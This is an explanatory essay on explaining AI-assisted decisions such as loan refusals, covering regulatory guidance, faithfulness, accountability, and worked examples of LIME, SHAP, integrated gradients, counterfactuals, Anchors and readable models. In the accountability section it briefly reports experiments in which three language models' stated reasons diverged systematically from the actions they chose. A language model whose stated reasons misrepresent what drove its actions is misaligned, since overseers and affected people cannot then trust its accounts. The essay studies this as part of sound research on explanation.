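# Explaining AI decisions: model explanations, the reasons given to people, and accountability

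## Model explanations and the reasons people are given

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. A model here is a procedure, usually fitted to records of past cases, that turns facts about a person into an output such as a score or a category. People who lose out often ask for an explanation, and the word has two meanings. Computer scientists mostly mean a *model explanation*, an account of how the model's output depends on its inputs or its inner workings. The *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, wants to know why the organisation turned her down, and its answer is a *decision rationale*.

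Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that several EU laws include a right to explanation as a means to transparency and accountability, but often base that right on technical forms of explanation. An accurate technical account of a model can still leave out most of what happened between an application and its refusal.

### From an application to a letter

A lender first gathers data on the applicant and reduces it to *features*, the separate inputs to the model. The model computes a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off. The lender may then apply further rules, such as a ban on lending to anyone already in default, or pass the file to an employee who can overrule the result. The lender reaches a decision only after these steps, and then sends the letter.

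Most of these steps lie outside the model. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, notes that banks differ in how much weight they give scores and where in their process they use them, and that each sets cut-offs to suit the risk it will accept. According to the FDIC, approval may be automatic, a matter of human judgement, or a mixture. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) also distinguishes between the prediction an algorithm produces and a decision.

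Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). In one example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), an insurer's software infers from drivers' social media posts whether they drive safely and converts the result into a risk score. The decision comes when the insurer bases a premium on that score. A companion page, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), deals with who made the decision. If a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the rest, the business made the decision and the machine applied its rule. But a lettings platform's software makes a decision itself when it weighs a person's rental history, payments and behaviour and then blocks a lease. A loan cut-off resembles both examples, because a person picked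 the number but whether an applicant clears it depends on an evaluation of her data. That evaluation seems to make a refusal closer to the lettings example.

Human review changes how a decision is reached only if the reviewer takes an active part in it. The ICO asks that a trained person with authority to change the outcome consider the relevant data for every applicant before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Such a reviewer may act on reasons that were never in the model, and studying the model will not reveal them.

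### A loan refusal in numbers

Consider an invented lender whose model uses three features: low income (I), high use of existing credit (U) and late payments (L). Each equals 1 if present and 0 if not. The model computes

Score = 70 − 8I − 10U − 6L − 8IU

and the lender grants a loan only if the score is above 60. The last term, 8IU, takes effect only when low income and high credit use occur together, so the pair costs more than the two features would cost separately. With three yes-or-no features there are eight possible applicants.

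| Low income | High credit use | Late payments | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 70 | loan |
| no | no | yes | 64 | loan |
| yes | no | no | 62 | loan |
| no | yes | no | 60 | refusal |
| yes | no | yes | 56 | refusal |
| no | yes | yes | 54 | refusal |
| yes | yes | no | 44 | refusal |
| yes | yes | yes | 38 | refusal |

The applicant in this example has all three features. She scores 38, and the lender refuses her. One of the lender's data scientists could give a complete model explanation in one sentence: the model starts at 70 and subtracts 8 points for low income, 10 for high credit use, 6 for late payments, and another 8 for the combination of low income and high credit use. In the refusal letter, the lender might give her income, her use of existing credit and her late payments as reasons.

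Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off to 35 to get more business. The applicant now gets her loan, but her score is still 38 and the data scientist's sentence is still correct, because it only ever explained the score. Similarly, if the data are wrong because the late payments belong to a stranger with the same name, the model explanation is still an accurate account of a score that the lender should never have computed. The letter covers everything from the data to the cut-off, even if its author didn't think about all of it, because the lender is using it to tell the applicant why she was refused.

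Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score from an outside provider to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinion, but a judge's written judgment cannot merely say that the expert has decided. On this view, a bank must likewise do more than report the score to its customer.

The two texts also have different authors and readers. A data scientist, or a piece of software, produces the model explanation for developers and auditors, and it succeeds if it matches what the model does. The lender addresses the letter to the applicant, who may never have heard of the model, so it has to be understandable and usable as well as true of the decision. Each text tends to serve the other's readers badly. In research that Górski cites, some of it his own, people without machine-learning experience were unsure what to make of passages in which an explanation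 method had marked the fragments most relevant to the model's classification. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Banks value models that their experts can interpret, mainly because this helps them improve the models and much less for the customer's sake.

There is an official definition of what the letter should contain. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* defines a "rationale explanation" as the reasons behind a decision, put to people in "an accessible and non-technical way". The regulator wrote this guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and the ICO and Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* presents it as good practice, without the force of a statutory code. (Newer guidance on AI was still forthcoming in November 2026, when the regulator listed it among its next steps in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising.)

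The rationale explanation is one of six types. A responsibility explanation tells people who developed and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. A data explanation covers the data behind the decision. The other three types cover fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on the person and on society. Each type can describe the process by which the organisation designed and governed the system, or the outcome in a particular case.

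The ICO treats the rationale explanation as building on the model explanation. The organisation first has to use a model explanation to find out which features and parameters weighed most. It then has to put these findings into everyday language and show how the statistical result applies to the circumstances of the person affected. If an employee took a meaningful part in the decision, the organisation must explain that employee's judgement too.

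### Faithful and plausible explanations

The data scientist could read the explanation off the formula because the lender has a *readable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow. Many models contain too many internal numbers for that, so analysts run a separate procedure after the model has produced its output to work out what mattered. The resulting explanation is *post hoc* and played no part in how the model reached the output.

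A *local* explanation concerns one output, and a *global* one describes the model's behaviour across all cases. The two can identify different factors as important. High credit use carries the largest single penalty in the lender's formula, but an applicant with low income, late payments and little debt, who scores 56 and gets no loan, loses no points for credit use.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents what the model did, and *plausible* if it convinces its reader. Suppose the lender blamed the refusal chiefly on late payments. Most readers would find this plausible, because they expect lenders to dislike late payments. But it would be unfaithful, because late payments accounted for only 6 of the 32 points the applicant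 lost, less than any other term in the formula. The data scientist's sentence is faithful but may well strike her as wrong, because it seems to count the same low income against her twice.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an imagined tool to show how easily a convincing explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. The tool explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use the tool make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. So neither users' satisfaction nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi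 and Goldberg's main worry is that a judge will see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so there is nearly always some input for which it doesn't match the model. It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and for what kind of case. The loan formula avoids this problem because the explanation is the model itself, though Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a designer's claim to have built an inherently interpretable model needs checking like any other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on models that generate text, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open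 problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

### Recourse, contestation and justification

The applicant needs different things from the letter depending on what she plans to do next. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes of explanation: recourse, contestation and justification. *Recourse* means knowing what to change to get a better decision next time. No single change is enough for this applicant, since the most she could reach with one is 56. She has to reduce her credit use and either raise her income or clear her record of late payments. Recourse assumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts that the refusal was sound and trusts that the advice is true of the model.

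*Contestation* is adversarial and concerns a past decision. The applicant thinks the lender made a mistake and wants it to reverse the refusal. Huang and Grote set a fairly modest standard for the information she needs. It should show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not settle the matter. For recourse, she needs to know which features she can change, whereas a charge of discrimination usually concerns features such as race or age, which she cannot easily change and which the lender should not have used. A single statement of the form "had this been different, you would have got the loan" therefore cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

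Even the right statement about a model may not be enough to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skill service jobs after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. His case required that a better test result would have got him an interview. It also required proof that his bipolar disorder caused the result and had little bearing on the work, which no explanation of the hiring model could provide. Huang and Grote assume full automation, which they concede is often unrealistic. If an employee makes the final decision, the person affected must also find out how the employee interpreted the model's recommendation.

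The ICO says a rationale explanation is meant to help people both challenge a decision and change their behaviour, which is difficult to do in one short text.

A *justification* gives grounds for holding that a decision, or the use of a model, is right under the norms that apply. Huang and Grote use the word for the question of whether an organisation may defensibly use a model for such decisions at all, given its reliability, fairness and legitimacy. Developers and decision makers bear the burden of proof for this kind of justification, whereas in contestation the decision subject has to find the error. Górski applies the word to the single refusal, and expects a justification to connect the facts of the case with the relevant law and contract terms in a chain of argument. Official vocabulary can blur the distinction between explanation and justification. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency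 and Explainability*, for example, uses "transparency" both for knowing why a model behaved as it did and for being able to defend the process and the outcome.

A rationale can describe the model accurately without justifying the decision. Suppose the lender correctly tells the applicant that the model took off 8 extra points because she combines low income with high credit use. If people in her position repay as reliably as anyone else, this accurate description gives her no good reason for the refusal. Conversely, an employee might write that the monthly repayments would leave the applicant too little to live on. That could be an excellent reason to refuse a loan, but if the score alone determined the decision, it played no part in the refusal, because the model has no feature for repayments or living costs.

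Some writers accept this gap as part of what justification is. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not explain how anyone actually made it. Górski notes that nobody expects judges to disclose their neuron firings or wandering thoughts, only to give legally sound reasons. But *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that an organisation can offer rational-looking grounds for an unjustifiable decision to discourage the recipient from contesting it. The comparison with judges works best when someone actually weighed the stated grounds. It is not much help to an applicant who suspects that the model marked her down for her age, because she needs to know what the model did.

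### Accountability

A lender can send a letter that is true and well justified and still be unaccountable. Many writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a political scientist's paper on the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its behaviour, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is not enough, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. The consequences need not be formal penalties or come from the forum itself, so an ombudsman with no power to punish can count as a forum if others can act on the findings.

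In the loan example, the lender is the actor, and a court, an ombudsman or a banking supervisor could be the forum. The refusal letter gives part of the explanation. If the applicant can only read it, and no one else can question the lender about it, she has received information, but the lender has not yet answered to anyone under Bovens's definition.

How accurately the account must describe the model is open to dispute. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose written reasons serve as its account, though they deny that it bears moral responsibility. They argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives because it cannot observe inner processes, so even a post hoc rationale is useful evidence. In their own experiments, the reasons that three language models stated diverged systematically from the actions they chose. Bovens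 does not fully support their argument, because his forum may question whether the information is adequate as well as whether the conduct is legitimate. A supervisor who has only the lender's letter can debate whether late payments are a fair ground for refusal, but cannot tell that they lost this applicant 6 points out of 32.

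## How the main explanation methods work

Analysts can use many post hoc methods to explain models that are too complex to read directly. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reviewed 30 recent surveys and found over 100 methods, about 90% of which appeared in fewer than ten of the surveys. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the counterfactual method DiCE are among the few that appear frequently.

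LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Counterfactual explanations give conditions that would have changed the outcome, while Anchors gives conditions that were enough to produce it. The loan model is small enough to check every method's result against the model's formula.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and yet behave fairly simply for people similar to one applicant. The method has four steps:

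1. Describe the case in yes-or-no terms that a person can understand. For a text these might be the presence or absence of each word, even if the model works with something more obscure.
2. Make altered copies of the case by switching some of these items off at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear formula with few terms, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

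In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

f is the model under study, z stands for each altered copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. Each copy has weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so no random sampling is necessary. With equal weights on all eight, the best linear formula starts at 72 and subtracts 12 points for low income, 14 for high credit use and 6 for late payments. A linear formula can't represent the extra 8-point penalty for combining low income with high credit use, so the fit splits it evenly between the two. As a result, the formula is off by 2 points for all eight applicants, and gives the applicant here 40 instead of 38.

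If the neighbourhood shrinks until almost all the weight lies on the applicant and the three copies that differ from her in one feature, the numbers become −16, −18 and −6. Each shows how many points she would regain by fixing that problem alone. The combination penalty counts in full under both income and credit use, so the numbers add up to −40, although she lost only 32 points. With a σ of about 0.95, each altered feature cuts a copy's weight to a third, and the numbers are −14, −16 and −6. All these calculations are correct, and the formula leaves the choice of σ to the user.

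The user also chooses the number of samples, the yes-or-no description and the number of features in the explanation. If the data scientist asked for two features, the explanation would leave out late payments. The choice of description can make a good explanation impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME usually explains images by hiding patches, and no single patch accounts for a tint that covers the whole picture.

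The random sampling also matters with larger models, since two runs can produce different copies and so different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sovrano and colleagues give LIME the lowest of five marks for stability, though they judged this from the literature by revising first drafts from ChatGPT. Users can at least measure how well the simple formula fits the sampled copies and report the fit alongside the coefficients.

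LIME is easier to defend as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer can see from this that the accuracy figure is not a reason to trust the classifier, even if the exact coefficients would change with a different σ.

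### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To explain a score, the analyst treats the features as players and the change in score as the payoff. The calculation needs a *baseline*, a reference case to compare the applicant with. Suppose the baseline is someone with none of the three problems, who scores 70. The analyst then turns the baseline into the applicant one feature at a time and records how much the score changes each time.

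The order of the switches matters. Low income takes off 8 points if it comes before high credit use and 16 if it comes after, because it then also triggers the combination penalty. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the average for income is −12. High credit use takes off 10 or 18 points, which averages to −14, and late payments take off 6 in any order. The three values sum to −32, which is the fall from 70 to 38.

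The general formula for feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods named SHAP on this formula. They consider attributions that add up, as LIME's do, and prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

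- *Local accuracy*: the numbers sum to the output being explained, counting from the starting value.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much in every combination, its number does not get worse.

LIME with its usual weights does not guarantee these conditions, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that make its fitting procedure compute Shapley values. With three features, those weights are equal for the six intermediate applicants and force the fitted formula to match the model exactly at 70 and 38. On the loan model, equal-weights LIME gives the same three coefficients, but only because the model's one combined penalty involves two features. If there were a penalty for having all three problems together, Shapley values would assign each feature a third of it, while equal-weights LIME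 would assign each a quarter.

Even with the proof, the numbers are incomplete. −12, −14 and −6 don't reveal that the model has a combination penalty, because a model that simply subtracted 12, 14 and 6 points would produce the same explanation. Splitting the penalty in half is a convention for dividing an effect that the two features caused jointly.

The numbers also depend on which output the analyst explains. So far that output has been the score, but the applicant cares about the refusal. To explain the refusal, the analyst can count a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0, start from the same baseline, and find which switch turns the loan into a refusal in each of the six orders. That switch is credit use in four orders, income in one and late payments in one. Credit use therefore gets two thirds of the refusal, while income and late payments get a sixth each, even though income accounted for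 twice as many points of the score as late payments.

The amount of computation is a practical problem, because three features give 8 combinations to evaluate but twenty give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Analysts can avoid this approximation for models built from decision trees. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), Tree SHAP efficiently computes exact values even for large collections of trees, such as XGBoost models and random forests. "Exact" here means calculated correctly for the chosen baseline.

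### What the baseline changes

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who scores 62 and whose only problem is a low income. Switching income now has no effect, because both people have the same value for it. The Shapley values become 0 for income, −18 for credit use and −6 for late payments, which sum to the fall from 62 to 38. The value for credit use now includes the whole combination penalty. Income no longer appears as a reason for the lower score, although the model, the applicant and her score are unchanged.

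Both sets of numbers are right. The first shows why she scored lower than a customer with no problems, and the second shows why she scored lower than other people on low incomes. A lender that serves mostly low-income customers might have a good reason to prefer the second, but a lender could also choose it to keep income out of its letters.

SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with a background group of people and averages over them. If the group consists of the eight possible applicants in equal numbers, the average score is 56, and the values are −7 for income, −8 for credit use and −3 for late payments. The values shrink because half the group shares each problem. For a feature that enters the formula on its own, Lundberg and Lee calculate the SHAP value by multiplying the feature's coefficient by the difference between the person's figure and the group's average. If only a tenth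 of the background group had late payments, the applicant's late payments would count for −5.4. So her explanation can change just because the lender has updated its sample of customers.

The results also depend on how the calculation treats correlated features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the expected score when only some features are known, which takes correlations into account, but their approximations often assume that features vary independently. Suppose the lender also records postcodes, which its model ignores, and low incomes are concentrated in some of them. The postcode can get a non-zero value under the original definition, because knowing it changes the expected score. It gets zero under the independence assumption, but the calculation may then use combinations of income and postcode that rarely occur.

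### Gradient methods

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. Developers use gradients to train neural networks, so they can compute them quickly. Computing the gradient for every pixel of a photograph and displaying the results as an image produces a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

To use gradients on the loan model, we have to let each yes-or-no feature take any value between 0 and 1. For the applicant, the gradient is −16 for income, −18 for credit use and −6 for late payments, the same values LIME gives in a very narrow neighbourhood. For a customer with no problems, it is −8, −10 and −6.

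A gradient describes how the output changes only very near one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant, even though only the input could have raised the output. Likewise, at a score of 38, no tiny change turns the lender's refusal into a loan, so every gradient of the decision is zero.

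Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The user picks a baseline, takes small steps along the path from it to the input, averages each feature's gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the input, so the user can check the result by summing them. On the path from the problem-free customer to the applicant, the gradient for income goes from −8 to −16 and averages −12, and the gradient for credit use goes from −10 to −18 and averages −14. The gradient for late payments stays at −6.

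These match the Shapley values, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the first input, because it remains the smaller one as both inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been changed to their actual values. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

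Both methods come with proofs of uniqueness, so the proofs cannot settle which method to use. Anyone defending a particular attribution has to defend the conditions that its method's proof assumes. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four new sets of conditions that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

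The baseline matters here too. For photographs, it is often an all-black image. The formula multiplies by the distance between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that is already black always gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. Low income disappeared from the loan explanation for the same reason.

The table collects the attributions for the applicant.

| Method and setting | Low income | High credit use | Late payments |
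|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline with no problems | −12 | −14 | −6 |
| Shapley values, baseline with low income | 0 | −18 | −6 |
| SHAP, average over all eight applicants | −7 | −8 | −3 |
| LIME, equal weights | −12 | −14 | −6 |
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | −16 | −18 | −6 |
| Gradient at the applicant | −16 | −18 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with no problems | −12 | −14 | −6 |

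High credit use comes first in every row. Income ranges from −16 to zero, which would matter a great deal to a lender deciding whether to mention income.

Even a stable attribution doesn't show how the model uses a feature. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this complaint about saliency maps in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Such a map shows where in the picture the evidence lies, but not why that evidence should point to a dog rather than a flute.

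### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving these explanations to the people affected by a decision. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the model works internally, and the lender doesn't have to reveal it.

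To find such a statement, a computer looks for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and gives the desired output y′:

minimise over x′, with λ increasing: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which the user can offer as alternatives.

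The results depend heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search treated race as a continuous number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned a change in one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added less to the distance.

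Wachter and colleagues' preferred distance adds up the changes after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies among people. This tends to alter few features, and it produced short statements, for example that a student would have reached the average with an exam score of 34.0. (For yes-or-no features the formula needs adjusting, since the measure of variation they use is zero whenever more than half of people share the same value.)

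For some Black students, the nearest case with an average grade also had a different race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. It describes only one of the ways in which the outcome depends on the inputs.

The loan example needs no search program, since we can list every change the applicant could make short of fixing everything.

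| What she corrects | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| late payments | 44 | refusal |
| low income | 54 | refusal |
| high credit use | 56 | refusal |
| low income and late payments | 60 | refusal |
| high credit use and late payments | 62 | loan |
| high credit use and low income | 64 | loan |

No single change would get the applicant approved. Suppose the lender correctly names high credit use as the main reason for refusal, in line with every attribution in the earlier table. She pays down her cards, applies again, and is refused with a score of 56. She also could not have worked out from the attributions which changes would be enough. Adding the Shapley values for credit use and late payments back to her original score of 38 gives 58, which is still a refusal, but if she fixed both problems, the model would give her 62 and approve the loan.

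Two pairs of changes would work, and the lender has to decide which to tell her about. If every change counts equally, the pairs are tied. Wachter and colleagues' distance measure would favour changing whichever feature varies more among applicants, which is a poor guide to what this woman can manage. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one might require a change the person cannot make. DiCE, the method that Sovrano and colleagues assessed, finds a varied set in a single search. Other programs restrict the search to changes a person can make. Górski mentions an applicant who cannot get younger but can cancel some credit cards.

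Most of these methods treat features as if they could change independently. Wachter and colleagues do so deliberately, because an accurate account of how features affect one another is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. The assumption is reasonable for checking whether the data contain an error but less reasonable as a guide to action, since a better-paid job might both raise the applicant's income and help her pay off her credit cards.

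### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that gives a set of conditions sufficient to produce the outcome, almost regardless of everything else. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also invented LIME, developed the method in *Anchors* (2018) because LIME users could not tell how far an explanation applied. For example, the word "not" might push a model towards a positive verdict in "not bad", and a user could wrongly expect it to have the same effect in other sentences.

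Each rule A has two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same outcome as the case being explained: prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], averaged over cases z that satisfy A.
- *Coverage* is the share of all cases to which the rule applies.

The method aims to find the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Checking every rule would take too long, so the basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it estimates the precision of each possible addition by running the model on sampled cases, then keeps the best one. It stops when the samples give high confidence that the rule meets the threshold. For a model predicting which loans would go bad on the website Lending Club, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less.

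In the invented example, high credit use alone is an anchor. It brings the score down to 60, and other problems can only lower it further, so all four applicants with high credit use are refused. The rule has a precision of 100% and covers half of the eight cases. Neither low income nor late payments is an anchor alone, because one of the four applicants with each problem gets a loan, which makes the precision 75%, but together they guarantee a refusal.

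These two rules explain the pattern of counterfactuals. The applicant satisfies both, and either is enough to refuse her, so she has to reduce her credit use to escape the first and fix either her income or her payment record to escape the second. A letter containing only the shorter rule would be accurate, but it would lead her to correct one problem when she needs to correct two.

Precision depends on which cases the program samples. If nearly every low-income applicant in the lender's records also had late payments or high credit use, a rule based on low income alone could pass the 95% threshold, even though the model would lend to a low-income applicant with no other problem. The user also has to divide continuous values such as income into bands. The Alan Turing Institute warns that this can discard information and create arbitrary cut-offs, and that the search may find no suitable rule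 if the threshold is strict. Sovrano and colleagues rate Anchors highest for brevity and lowest for stability, because the random search can return different rules on different runs.

### Readable models

All these choices arise because a separate procedure produces the explanation. The alternative is to use a readable model from the start. Common types are scorecards, short decision trees or rule lists, and additive models.

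A scorecard assigns a few points to each item and adds them up. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items about age and past arrests, each worth 1 or −1. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 4 to 95.3%. A machine-learning algorithm chose both the items and the points, although the card looks like one that people might have designed.

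A decision tree applies a series of tests to each case, and a rule list does the same in a fixed order. A very short rule list reproduces the lender's decisions for all eight applicants without computing a score: refuse if credit use is high; otherwise refuse if the applicant has both low income and late payments; otherwise lend.

An additive model replaces fixed points with a curve for each feature, so that the effect of income, say, can rise steeply at first and then level off:

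output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can plot and inspect each curve separately. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which learns the curves gradually from data and adds terms for pairs of features that matter together. The loan formula is a small additive model with one pair term, the combination penalty. If the lender deleted that term, the formula would be an ordinary scorecard. The applicant would score 46 instead of 38, but all eight decisions would stay the same at the current cut-off.

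To build models of this kind, an algorithm has to balance errors against size. Rudin writes the goal for rule-based models as

minimise: (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ at 0.01, the model gains an extra rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best solution is computationally hard, which is one reason developers often prefer to use an opaque model and explain it afterwards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that explicitly seek small models take significantly longer to train.

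Readability is also a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues observed in their LIME paper that nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of contributing features. An EBM with many features and pair terms can be inspected in principle, but to a customer it would be as unreadable as a neural network.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Rudin rejects the idea that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of income and payment history, rather than photographs or sound. Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data, and that people who can understand a model find mistakes in the data and improve it. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, while interpreting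 the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

Rudin's most famous example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is a strong argument against COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning in general because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand. Testing the broader claim requires comparing readable models with the best opaque ones.

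Some recent comparisons support Rudin. Billa and colleagues cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost, a popular opaque method built from many decision trees, across datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. However, the EBM's four interaction terms were picked by a procedure that draws on a large opaque model.

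Smaller models seem to lose only a little accuracy. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested a compact method on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. Its average AUC was within 1.4 points of carefully tuned tree-based models, with 14 to 28 times fewer components to inspect. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so with a gap of 1.4 points, a lender would misorder about 14 more pairs in every thousand. The EBM did slightly but significantly better than the compact method, but its tables were much larger to read.

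The evidence against parity comes from public leaderboards. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. Its first round of tests included EBMs and linear models. The best results from a single type of model generally came from combining many tuned versions of it, which makes even a readable type harder to read. Tree-based models were still strong, but neural networks had caught up with them. *Tabular foundation models* excelled on smaller datasets. These are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies past cases as examples, and the network predicts new ones without further training.

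By November 2026 such models held leading places on the TabArena benchmark. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a technical report on one of them, reports that the Seldon model ranks fourth among 109 entries, behind rivals that include the pretrained models LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular. TabArena leaves out data that change over time, a serious omission for lending, where a model learns from old loans to judge new ones. But *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained models also lead on tasks that predict a quantity in BeyondArena, a newer benchmark whose 142 datasets include tasks split by time.

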